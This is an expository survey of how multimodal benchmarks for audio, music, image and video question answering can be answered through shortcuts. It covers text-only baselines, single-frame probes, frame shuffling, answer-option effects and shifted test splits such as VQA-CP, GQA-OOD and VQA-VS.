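Some types of MMAU-Pro questions are easier to answer from text alone than others. Foo and colleagues found that adding audio raised accuracy from 33.0% to 57.6% on speech questions, but only from 41.6% to 44.5% on questions about other sounds. On free-text questions, the models scored slightly lower with audio (66.0%) than without it (67.9%). A small language model graded those answers, and it may have given credit for plausible guesses.

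### Writing better wrong options

Text-only models can also answer many music benchmark questions without the audio. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, gave eleven text-only models the questions from MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice benchmark. Many models declined to answer until the researchers told them to guess. Eight then scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. Llama 3 8B beat OpenMU, an audio-language model built on it.

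In one MuChoMusic question, the model must choose which instrument starts the piece from a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B eliminated the tune because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs, and got the answer right. By design, MuChoMusic includes options like the tune, which are true of the recording but don't answer the question. These options help researchers diagnose errors, but a model can also rule them out without the recording.

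Zang and colleagues kept the questions and right answers but replaced the wrong options. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a large pool of candidates, and the researchers used a small text model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to pick the most tempting ones. They scored each set of options with a Perceptual Index:

PI = probability on the wrong options / probability on all options

An index of 0.9 means that the small model, given only the text, assigns the right answer a probability of 10%. The average index rose from 0.43 to 0.86. Text-only models then scored close to chance, and audio-language models given noise fell to around or below chance. Newer benchmarks don't always take this step. Models still beat chance without the music in *Music I Care About* (2026), which recommends Zang and colleagues' method as a remedy.

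### Removing questions that models answer in silence

Another approach is to discard the questions that models can answer without listening. He, Du and colleagues developed such a filter for AudioMCQ, a set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions. A language model had written the questions and been told to make them unanswerable without the audio. For 54.8% of the questions, at least two of three audio-language models still chose the correct answer when given a silent recording. Independent guessing would produce that result on about 16% of the questions, so luck explains only part of it. The share was 75.5% for questions from a source that emphasises reasoning, but 26.7% for questions about when sounds occur.

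The DCASE challenge, a yearly competition in machine listening, used a stricter version for its 2026 question-answering task. As He, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, the organisers applied four checks:

- They gave several audio-language models a silent recording and dropped the question if more than one answered correctly.
- They measured each option's perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds the text, and dropped the question if the right option was the least surprising.
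- They dropped the question if a text-only model could answer it from general knowledge.
- People checked that the recording supported the right answer and ruled out the others.

The final evaluation set has 3,000 questions. According to DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering* page, a small portion came from MMAU, MMAR and the spoken-language benchmark MMSU, and annotators wrote the rest.

Fourteen teams entered 36 systems, which scored between 31.9% and 58.3%, with a median of 50.9%. The winner combined MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-Omni-30B. DCASE lists a score of 53.2% for the unmodified Qwen3-Omni-30B, only about 5 points below the winner. All 36 systems missed the same 233 questions.

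Entrants scored 11.9 points lower on average on the evaluation set than on the 1,607 development questions. The organisers had made the evaluation set harder, and the unmodified Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 9.3 points lower too, so difficulty probably accounts for most of the drop. A few systems fell by about 25 points, which suggests their designers had tuned them too closely to the development questions.

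It's less clear whether a filter built with one group of models works for others. Zang and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. Their index comes from one small model, but its correlation with accuracy across all eleven text-only models was −0.74, so questions that were hard for the small model were usually hard for the others too. That leaves nearly half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the small model was one of the eleven. He, Du and colleagues found larger differences between audio-language models. On questions about one collection of speech recordings, Audio Flamingo 2 scored 35.0% with silence and Kimi-Audio scored 58.4%, so the choice of models affects which questions the filter keeps. A later model with more knowledge may also answer questions that every model in the filter got wrong.

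The DCASE results don't show whether models can answer the questions without audio, because they come from runs with audio. Running new models on the 3,000 questions without audio would test this directly. The perplexity check may also introduce a new shortcut. The right option is never the least surprising one, so someone who knew which option was least surprising could rule it out and guess among the other three, which would raise the expected score from 25% to 33%.

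### Videos whose soundtrack adds little

Questions about video with sound can have the opposite weakness, where the picture makes the soundtrack unnecessary. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o only the middle frame of each video and no sound. It reports that the model answered about 76% of the questions in the AVQA dataset correctly in both of two runs, compared with 4% in WorldSense and 1% in AVSpeakerBench.

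The 76% is strong evidence that most of that dataset's questions don't require listening, even allowing for luck. The low figures are harder to interpret. With four options, two independent random guesses would both be right about 6% of the time, so GPT-4o may often have refused to answer, which the paper counts as wrong.

Some benchmarks deliberately use pictures and sounds that conflict. One part of AVHBench asks about sounds while the picture suggests a wrong answer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that removing the picture lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.6% to 73.0%. If the pictures had misled models on average, removing them should have raised accuracy. A good score on these questions is therefore little evidence that a model can resist a misleading picture.

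## Shortcuts that use a single frame, a co-occurrence or the answer options

A model whose accuracy drops sharply without the video must be using the video, but it may still be taking a shortcut. For example, it might recognise a tennis racket in one frame and answer "tennis" to every question about sport. A blind test won't expose this shortcut, because removing the video lowers accuracy whether the model relies on one frame or follows the whole clip. To catch such shortcuts, researchers have to keep the video and change something else, such as the number or order of the frames, the events in the clip, or when the model sees the answer options.

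### Answering from one frame

The simplest test gives the model one random frame, but that frame may be blurred or show nothing useful. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, therefore built a probe that chooses its frame. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, turns a sample of frames into vectors. A small selector, trained on the benchmark's questions, receives these vectors in no particular order and selects one. The probe picks the answer option whose text best matches that frame.

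| Benchmark | Random frame | Chosen frame | Best video model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC | 84.8% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| How2QA | 50.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| NExT-QA | 43.7% | 49.2% | 50.4% |

NExT-QA was designed to test understanding of causes and the order of events, yet a probe that used one frame nearly matched a video model on it. The probe did slightly better than the video model on questions about causes (48.3% against 46.8%) but worse on questions about time (46.7% against 52.1%). *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) similarly reports competitive results for a model that saw one random frame per video in training, although the model combined several frames at test time.

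These results show that some questions can be answered with a shortcut, but not whether other models use it. The results are also dated. In tests by Piercy and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86.7% on NExT-QA, 37 points above the probe. The probe can't account for that gap, though a modern model could probably get more out of one frame than CLIP does.

Buch and colleagues also used their probe to pick out a harder subset of NExT-QA, where the probe scored 20.2%, which is chance, and a video model scored 44.1%. In *Dissecting Multimodality in VideoQA Transformer Models by Impairing Modality Fusion*, Rawal, Matyasko and colleagues (2024) tested FrozenBiLM on the same questions, and it scored 55.7% with the video and 55.8% without it. Removing questions that can be answered from a single frame can therefore leave questions that can be answered without the video, so a benchmark needs both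 a single-frame test and a blind test.

### Shuffling and reversing the frames

A model can use many frames and still ignore their order. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in seven benchmarks by running GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without the video, with the frames in order, and with the frames shuffled in two ways. They call a question text-answerable if both models get it right without the video. A remaining question is order-independent if both models are right in every run with frames, and order-dependent if either model is right with the ordered frames but wrong after shuffling.

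| Benchmark | Text-answerable | Order-independent | Order-dependent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| EgoSchema | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| VideoMME | 31.1% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| Perception Test | 19.0% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 31.9% |
| LongVideoBench | 27.2% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| MLVU | 28.6% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| LVBench | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

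The order-dependent shares are rough estimates. If two models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on the ordered frames and wrong on a single shuffled run 34% of the time, so some questions counted as order-dependent may just get unstable answers. But the last column includes questions that were too hard for both models, and some of those may well depend on order.

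Comparisons between models can also mislead when a category is small. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 20 more questions correctly than LLaVA-Video-7B. Text-answerable questions accounted for 17 of those 20, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that Qwen2-VL-7B's lead comes from its language model. They also say it has a weaker grasp of time, but this is based on only 45 order-dependent questions, of which Qwen2-VL-7B answered 17 correctly (37.8%) and LLaVA-Video-7B answered 21 (46.7%).

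An answer that survives shuffling isn't always a shortcut. One VideoMME question asks what speed a car's dashboard shows, and a single frame is all that anyone should need. Shuffling reveals a shortcut only if the question is supposed to test order or change, as in the benchmark TempCompass. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, tested two families of open models on it and measured two gains. The multi-frame gain is accuracy with the full video minus accuracy with one repeated frame. The order gain is accuracy with the full video minus accuracy with shuffled frames. Both are in percentage points:

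| Question about | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 | Order gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The models need several frames to judge speed, but the order of those frames hardly matters. One frame is almost enough for them to name an action, and they answer about half of those questions correctly with blank frames, where chance is 29%. On questions about the order of events, shuffling the frames lowers accuracy more than keeping only the first frame, because the first frame can show which event came first.

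Reversing the frames is more informative than shuffling them because it changes the right answer in a predictable way. For example, a background that turned from pink to blue now turns from blue to pink. Rahman showed reversed clips to seven models, and for six of them, 59–75% of the errors matched the right answer for the original clip, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. These models partly answered according to how such events usually unfold. This shortcut uses the images and helps on ordinary clips, so neither a blind test nor an ordinary accuracy score reveals it.

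Rahman then reversed the frames but left the position numbers that the model attaches to them in their original order. Qwen3-VL tended to report the reversed event, while Molmo2 reported the original one, which it had not been shown. Following the position numbers isn't a shortcut on normal video, where they are correct. Both families score about 20 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, so that comparison doesn't distinguish them.

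Video models can learn to use the order of frames. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) trained video models to judge claims about the order of events. Shuffling the frames moved the trained models' performance towards chance, and reversing them pushed it below chance, as expected if the models use frame order.

### A word plus an object

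The tennis racket comes from *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, a study of questions about photographs. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) listed the words in each training question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then searched for combinations that occurred at least about eight times and predicted one answer at least 30% of the time. One of the resulting rules was:

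"what" + "sport" + a racket in the image → "tennis"

This rule was right for 98% of the 667 training questions and 99% of the 291 validation questions it matched. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when someone is holding a racket in front of a soccer field. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules the search found combined words with objects.

Dancette and colleagues used the rules to build VQA-CounterExamples, a test made up of the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. The easy questions are those that at least one rule answers correctly.

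| System | All questions | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.3% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Network given only the question | 44.1% | 58.6% | 11.6% |
| UpDown | 63.5% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 80.5% | 39.2% |

Shortcuts don't explain all of the drop of more than 40 points from easy questions to counterexamples. Counterexamples less often have "yes" or "no" as the answer, which makes them harder to guess, and they may be harder in other ways. The models' wrong answers are better evidence of shortcuts. One rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the image shows a man, a hand and a surfboard. UpDown and ViLBERT gave that answer to all 55 matching validation questions, including the seven or so where it was wrong. The question-only network gave it to 24% of the 55, so the wording alone doesn't explain the error.

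Methods that reduce reliance on the question's wording did little to reduce reliance on these rules. One of them, LMH+CSS, had raised UpDown's accuracy from 39.7% to 59.0% on a test set with changed answer frequencies. It raised accuracy on the counterexamples by only 0.45 points and lowered accuracy on the easy questions by 14.6 points. The best of the seven methods tested gained 0.5 points on the counterexamples.

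### Testing whether a model links words to frames

Rule mining requires a list of objects and a guess about what form the shortcut takes. Rawal and colleagues' QUAG test looks inside the model instead. In self-attention, each token's new vector is a weighted sum of vectors from all the tokens. For the words of the question, this is

new text vectors = A_TV · (video vectors) + A_TT · (text vectors)

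where A_TV holds the weights that the words place on the video and A_TT those they place on each other. The video tokens have two matching blocks, A_VV and A_VT. QUAG replaces the weights in a chosen block with their average, row by row. If a word gives three video tokens the weights 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, each becomes 0.13. The word still receives the same amount of video information, but it can't favour the token that matters. When QUAG averages both A_TV and A_VT, the model can no longer link particular words to particular parts of the video.

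| Condition | FrozenBiLM, NExT-QA | FrozenBiLM, ActivityNet-QA | JustAsk, NExT-QA | JustAsk, ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.8% | 43.6% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| No video | 55.7% | 32.2% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| Links between words and video averaged | 56.0% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 38.3% |

A blind test shows that FrozenBiLM doesn't benefit from the video on NExT-QA. It does benefit on ActivityNet-QA, where averaging the links lowers its score as much as removing the video. A blind test doesn't show how little JustAsk depends on the links. JustAsk loses more than 10 points without the video, but less than half a point when QUAG averages the links. A general impression of the clip seems to be enough for it, and a rule like the racket rule needs nothing more. QUAG can't identify the rule, though, and the result may reflect the questions as much as the model, since a model doesn't need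 to link words to frames if the questions can be answered without doing so.

Rawal and colleagues therefore built CLAVI, a set of yes/no questions that require such links. They took videos of people doing household tasks and swapped the order of two actions, so that someone who took food and then held clothes now holds the clothes first. They also changed "before" to "after" and "beginning" to "end" in the questions. Each swap reverses the right answer. A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers both the original and the swapped version correctly.

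After training on CLAVI, four models had balanced accuracies of 72–81%. All four were consistent more than 90% of the time on control questions, which they could answer by checking whether an action occurs. On the questions about order, three of the four were consistent on less than 4% of pairs. Random guessing would give 25%, so these three must usually have given the same answer to both members of a pair, which suggests that they recognised the actions but ignored their timing. The fourth model, FrozenBiLM, was consistent on 54% of pairs when the video changed and 57% when the question changed.

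Those models are old and small, and the edited videos contain visible cuts, but paired clips still expose inconsistencies in newer models. *CCTVBench* (2026), which pairs traffic clips with nearly identical counterfactual ones, found that models with high balanced accuracy could still answer inconsistently. Even strong models sometimes answered "yes" when asked about an event in the counterfactual clip.

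### Which inputs a question needs, and which moment

Another way to look for partial evidence is to remove one input at a time. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the subtitles, the video frames, or both. For each question, they calculated a modality importance score for each input, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

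- score for video = (both inputs) − (subtitles alone)
- score for subtitles = (both inputs) − (video alone)

If the model is right only when it has both inputs, both scores are 1 and the question requires combining them. Such questions made up 2.1% of those sampled from TVQA (which is about television shows), 2.4% of those in LifeQA, and 0.6% of those sampled from the AVQA dataset. In AVQA, either input alone was enough for 78.5% of the questions.

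Park and colleagues' method probably undercounts questions that need both inputs. For long clips, they split the video into segments and counted a question as answered correctly if the model got it right from any segment. In the AVQA dataset, they replaced the sound with a written label such as "civil defense siren", which can give the answer away. They also didn't run the model without either input, so questions that it could answer from the text alone count as answerable from either. In the original TVQA tests, people scored 62% with the video, 73% with the subtitles and 89% with both, so as many as 16% of the questions may have required both.

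The score also can't detect a rule that chooses an answer from a word in the question and an object in the picture. The model always has the question, so a racket in the picture, for example, would make the question look answerable from the video.

NExT-GQA catches some of these cases because it also checks the segment that a model marks as its evidence. A model that answers from an unrelated frame fails if it marks that frame. But the marked segment doesn't have to cover all of the evidence. If the evidence lasts six seconds, a one-second segment within it passes, so a model can pass using very little of the event. A model that relies on the racket rule can also pass if the racket appears during the event.

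### What the answer options contribute

Another shortcut is to match the answer options to the picture. *Read, Look or Listen?* (2023) describes a TVQA question about what Phoebe, a character in *Friends*, does after saying she has had only six drinks. The right answer is that she puts food in her mouth, and no other option describes something that happens in the clip, so a model can choose it without understanding when she spoke. A blind test doesn't detect this shortcut, and neither does Piercy and colleagues' no-question run, which hid the options along with the question. Giving the model the video and options but no question would test for it directly.

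Piercy and colleagues studied a different possibility, that options tell a model what to look for. They tested three agents, systems that search a video over many steps by calling tools, for example to find a clip or inspect frames. With Option-Delayed Replay, the agent first works through the whole search without seeing the options. The researchers then restore its saved record, either halfway through or at the end, and reveal the options. At the last step, the agent can only choose an answer. These are the results for one agent, Gaia:

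| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the last step | Free text matched to an option | Free text judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 55.5% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 80.2% | 80.8% | 72.8% | 18.2% |
| LVBench | 82.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 58.7% |
| QBench-Video | 68.3% | 68.1% | 65.6% | 60.8% | 51.6% |
| Perception Test | 80.6% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 73.6% | 64.1% |
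| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

In all 18 comparisons (three agents on six benchmarks), showing the options only at the last step gave a score within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice. Most of the advantage of multiple choice therefore arises when the agent selects an answer rather than while it searches. Restarting from a saved record doesn't explain the result, because scores were about the same when the agents ran from scratch and saw the options only at the end.

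The answer options changed the agents' search slightly. When the options appeared halfway through, the agents searched for a clip in 10.1% of next steps, up from 4.0%, and inspected frames in 70.2%, down from 76.2%. They didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

Showing the options at the last step gives some legitimate help, because they indicate how detailed the answer should be. Matching free text to an option afterwards should give some of the same help, but it scored lower than last-step disclosure in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Part of that shortfall arose because the matching model picked no option for 3–21% of answers, which were all counted as wrong. The gap between multiple choice and judged free text is even less certain, with the average ranging from 13.0 to 42.2 points depending on how high a rating an answer needed to count as correct.

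Option-Delayed Replay keeps the answer options out of the search, but it doesn't ensure that the agent bases its final choice on what the search found. The agent can still eliminate implausible options at the end, and the method can't detect this. Gaia scores 44.4% on EgoSchema without any video, and whatever lets it do so is still available at the last step.

Shuffling the options doesn't detect elimination either. It changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of the six benchmarks, because it moves the options without changing their content. If the wok is the only sensible place to pour cooking oil, it still is after moving from option A to option D. Detecting shortcuts that use the options' content requires rewriting the wrong options, as Zang and colleagues did for music questions.

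Hiding the answer options may matter more when the question is less specific. *FADE* (2026) studied videos in which something violates physics or common sense. Models did well when the text proposed what might be wrong, but much worse when they had to discover, locate and explain the event themselves. Piercy and colleagues' agents always had the question, which usually specified what to look for. Their result therefore shows that options add little when a specific question already guides the search, and it may not extend to open-ended searches.

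## Test splits that change how often each answer occurs

The tests described so far remove or alter part of the model's input. Researchers can also build a shifted split, which leaves every question and picture intact but changes which questions go into the test, so that answers that were common in training become rare.

Suppose the answer to "What colour is the dog?" is "white" 70% of the time and "red" 30% of the time in training, but "white" 30% of the time and "red" 70% of the time in the test. A model that always answers "white" scores 70% on questions distributed as in training and 30% on the shifted test. A grounded model that recognises each colour correctly 90% of the time scores 90% on both.

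Many models will fall somewhere in between. If a model recognises the colour in a share g of the pictures and answers "white" for the rest, its accuracy is

in-distribution: g + 0.7(1 − g)

shifted: g + 0.3(1 − g)

The drop is 0.4(1 − g). With g = 0.5, the model's accuracy falls from 85% to 65% because it relied on the prior for half of the questions. That is not necessarily a mistake. If half the pictures were too dark to show the dog's colour, a model that used all the available evidence would lose the same 20 points.

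### VQA-CP

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to questions about photographs. Its split, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), has one version for each of two editions of the VQA dataset. The second edition, VQA v2, contains the image pairs that Goyal and colleagues collected. Those pairs weaken the language prior, but the remaining prior is the same in training and testing, so learning it still improves a model's test accuracy.

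They built each version of VQA-CP as follows:

1. Merge the original training and validation questions. (The answers to the original test questions aren't public.)
2. Group the questions that share both a type, meaning their first few words, and a right answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white", while a black dog belongs to another group.
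3. Go through the groups in turn, and put each one in the test set unless it is already in the training set.
4. After each step, list the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training set doesn't yet cover. Add to the training set the unassigned group that covers the most of them.
5. Stop when the test set has about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups in the training set.

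The second version has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Because of step 4, 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in training. But how often each answer occurs differs between the two sets. For questions that begin "what sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

This shift is more drastic than the one in the dog example, where training included some red dogs. Because each group goes entirely into either training or the test, a given answer to a given question type should never occur in both. For example, in the first version of VQA-CP, the usual answer to questions that begin "Is there a" is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. Training on those questions does almost nothing to teach a model to use the picture, so it has to learn that from other types of question.

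Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested existing systems on both the original data and the new split. These are the results for the second edition:

| System | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% | 64.4% | 19.4% |
| Network given only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
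| Basic network with question and image | 51.6% | 19.7% | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% | 73.4% | 38.9% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

Every system lost between 23 and 32 points. The first system would score zero on VQA-CP if the people who supplied the answers had always agreed. The yes/no scores are the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Random guessing would get about half of those questions right, but the networks that received the image scored only 34–41%, so they must often have given the usual training answer when the other answer was correct. MCB, which had won a 2016 competition on this task, lost 37 points on yes/no questions, 26 on questions about numbers and 11 on the rest.

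Agrawal and colleagues also designed a network, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, 6.3 points above SAN, the network it was built on. Almost all of that gain came from yes/no questions, on which it scored 58.0%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, it was only 0.4 points better than SAN, and on the original VQA v2 it was 3.8 points worse.

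VQA-CP has three weaknesses as a test. It has no in-distribution test set, so researchers who want an in-distribution score for comparison have to retrain the network on the original data. SAN's scores of 52.0% and 25.0% therefore belong to two separately trained networks. VQA-CP also came without a validation set for choosing a method's settings, and Kervadec and colleagues observed that most developers of debiasing methods seemed to have used the test set instead. The practice has continued. Wen, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhanced Reasoning via Multimodal LLMs and Collaborative Inference* that existing methods typically tailor their strategy to the shifted questions and select the best model on them. The shift is also so extreme and predictable that a method can score higher just by favouring answers that were rare in training.

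### GQA-OOD

Kervadec and colleagues designed GQA-OOD to avoid these problems. They left the training data alone and divided the test questions by how common their answers are. Their source was GQA, a dataset of computer-generated questions about photographs, which already groups questions by both their type and the thing they ask about. For each group, they measured how evenly the answers are spread, using normalised entropy:

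ē = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln d

Here pᵢ is the share of questions with answer i, and d is the number of possible answers in the group. The measure is 1 if all the answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer's share approaches 100%. Kervadec and colleagues kept only groups below 0.9. The dogs in the example are 70% white and 30% red, so their normalised entropy is 0.61 / 0.69 = 0.88 and the group would be kept. A 65:35 split would be excluded because its normalised entropy is 0.93.

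Within each group, an answer is in the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer, and in the head otherwise. If a group has 70 white dogs and 30 red ones, the average is 50 and the threshold is 60, so "white" is in the head and "red" is in the tail. The test set has 2,796 questions, 1,733 in the head and 1,063 in the tail. A validation set of 51,045 questions is divided the same way, so developers can choose settings without using the test set.

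| System | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the question type | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Network given only the question | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| UpDown | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| MCAN | 53.4% | 46.5% |
| BAN4 | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| MMN | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% |

The five networks that used the image scored 5 to 8 points lower on the tail than on the head. These gaps are much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, as expected when the training data includes the rare answers. The ranking of the best networks is uncertain, because a score near 50% on 1,063 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points.

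The network given only the question still guessed 24% of the tail questions correctly, likely in part because the groups are narrow. For example, "red" may be rare for violets but common for flowers in general, so a model that answers with a common flower color can be right about a red violet.

To check that tail accuracy detects bias, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDown on GQA's standard training set, which was balanced to make answer frequencies more even, and separately on the raw set. Overall accuracy differed by only 0.9 points between the two, but tail accuracy differed by 3.5 points, and by 6.3 points when the tail included only the very rarest answers.

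Another of their experiments suggests that poor vision causes much of the reliance on priors. They trained a network that received a correct list of the objects in each picture instead of image features. As answers became rarer, its accuracy barely changed, while the accuracy of ordinary networks fell steeply. All the networks were trained on questions with the same uneven answers, but the one with correct object lists seems to have had little need for the prior.

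### Several shortcuts at once

A model can do well on a split that changes the answer frequencies for each question type and still use other shortcuts, such as associating a racket with tennis. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced VQA-VS, which has nine shifted test sets, each for a different kind of clue. Four involve only the question (its type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, or the type plus a keyword), two involve only objects in the image, and three combine words with an object.

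To choose a question's keyword, they calculated how strongly each word w is associated with the right answer a:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) · f(a) / K) ]

Each f is the number of questions with the word, with the answer, or with both, and K is the total number of questions. Say 50 of 1,000 questions contain "banana", 40 have the answer "yellow", and 30 have both. If the word and the answer were unrelated, we would expect 2 questions to have both, so the ratio is 15. The word with the highest ratio becomes the keyword. Si and colleagues then grouped questions by keyword and applied Kervadec and colleagues' entropy and tail rules. They did the same for the other eight clues.

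All nine sets come from a random quarter of the VQA v2 questions, which also serves as an in-distribution test. A single trained network can therefore take every test:

| System | In-distribution | Shifted by question type | Shifted by keyword | Shifted by object | Average of all nine | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 65.2% | 32.4% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 46.8% | 41.6% |
| UpDown with LMH | 56.9% | 33.4% | 44.0% | 33.7% | 45.9% | 52.0% |
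| LXMERT | 72.2% | 36.5% | 52.0% | 37.7% | 53.7% | 47.2% |

LMH, a debiasing method that uses the question type to model the bias, raised UpDown's score by more than 10 points on VQA-CP v2 but lowered its average on the nine shifted sets. The gap between the in-distribution score and that average shrank from 18 points to 11, but only because the in-distribution score fell by 8. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the shifted score also rises.

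LXMERT, which was pretrained on about 9 million image-text pairs, beat UpDown on all nine sets. Si and colleagues conclude that better joint representations of images and text help overcome shortcuts. But LXMERT led by 7 points on both the in-distribution test and the shifted average, so it may simply be better at answering questions in general.

Some of the nine sets overlap, so they don't isolate nine separate shortcuts. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set, so low scores on both could come from the same shortcut. Like Dancette and colleagues' counterexamples, questions with rare answers may also be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency.

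VQA-VS also shows that the lack of a validation set in VQA-CP can change which method scores higher. A debiasing method called SSL beat plain UpDown by 0.2 points when Si and colleagues used the shifted test questions to select the best version of each network, but was 1.2 points worse when they selected on in-distribution validation questions.

### Multiple-choice questions about video

In multiple choice, each question has its own options, so researchers have no common list of answers whose frequencies they could shift. But some options still tend to be correct more often than others when they appear. Suppose "play with toy" is often an option for videos of babies and is usually correct. A model can then choose it whenever it recognises a baby, whatever the question is.

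Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *NExT-OOD*, call this kind of link a vision-answer bias. A question-answer bias is a link between the words of the question and the right option. They adapted NExT-QA into three test sets, one for each bias and one for both, and left the training set unchanged (*NExT-OOD Dataset*, 2023). According to *VideoQA in the Era of LLMs* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), NExT-OOD aims to balance the objects and actions mentioned in right and wrong options, so that a familiar object or action no longer signals the right option.

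Xiao and colleagues compared the best earlier result with two systems built on language models:

| System | NExT-QA | Vision-answer shift | Question-answer shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system, no large language model | 43.7% | 39.6% | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| FrozenGQA | 73.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| SeViLA | 71.8% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 70.0% |

Random guessing would score 20%, so the earlier system's margin over guessing shrank by a third when both biases shifted. The newer systems lost less than 2 points on every set.

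Even so, the models probably do use these shortcuts, judging by other results from Xiao and colleagues. On NExT-GQA, which is based on NExT-QA, FrozenGQA scored 70.8%, and its language model scored 56.7% after training and testing without any video. The researchers also rewrote the options for about 1,000 NExT-QA questions, with help from GPT-4 and human checkers, so that most of the wrong options mentioned objects in the video. SeViLA's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 52.0%, ten times its drop on NExT-OOD's vision-answer set. GPT-4o, which had no training on the dataset, fell from 70.5% to 60.6%. Some of the new options may be harder to rule out, but the original ones clearly helped SeViLA.

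Xiao and colleagues suspect that NExT-OOD accidentally introduced new clues that a language model can easily spot, such as options that don't fit the question. The makers of a shifted split can also only change regularities they have found in a known training set. A language model has learned many others in its earlier training, so a split that is out-of-distribution for a small network may not be for a large one. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) similarly notes that the original analysis of vision-answer bias covered only conventional models.

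Xiao and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on a dataset still favoured the most common answers when answering open-ended questions.

### Other kinds of shift

A test set can differ from the training data even if its answer frequencies don't. Agrawal and colleagues kept the kinds of photographs in VQA-CP the same because they wanted to study answers rather than unfamiliar images. *VUDG* (2025) instead varies the kind of video. It covers 11 visual domains, and a model can be trained on some and tested on others. If the model does worse on the new domains, it may just have trouble recognising things in unfamiliar footage, even if it never relied on a language prior.

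A test question can also have a new answer, one that never occurred in training. *Open-vocabulary Video Question Answering* (2023) points out that VQA-CP and GQA-OOD don't test this. A classifier with a closed answer list can't choose an answer outside the list, so it will fail on such questions however well it uses the video. The benchmark instead has models compare a vector for the video and question with a vector for each candidate answer, and the candidates can include new answers.

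Test questions can also differ from training questions by combining familiar things in new ways. A model might have learned about phones, and about what happens after someone puts an object down, without being trained on a question about both together. *AGQA* (2021) tests this kind of generalisation with computer-generated questions about 9,600 real videos, such as "What did the person hold after putting a phone down?", where the answer is "bottle".

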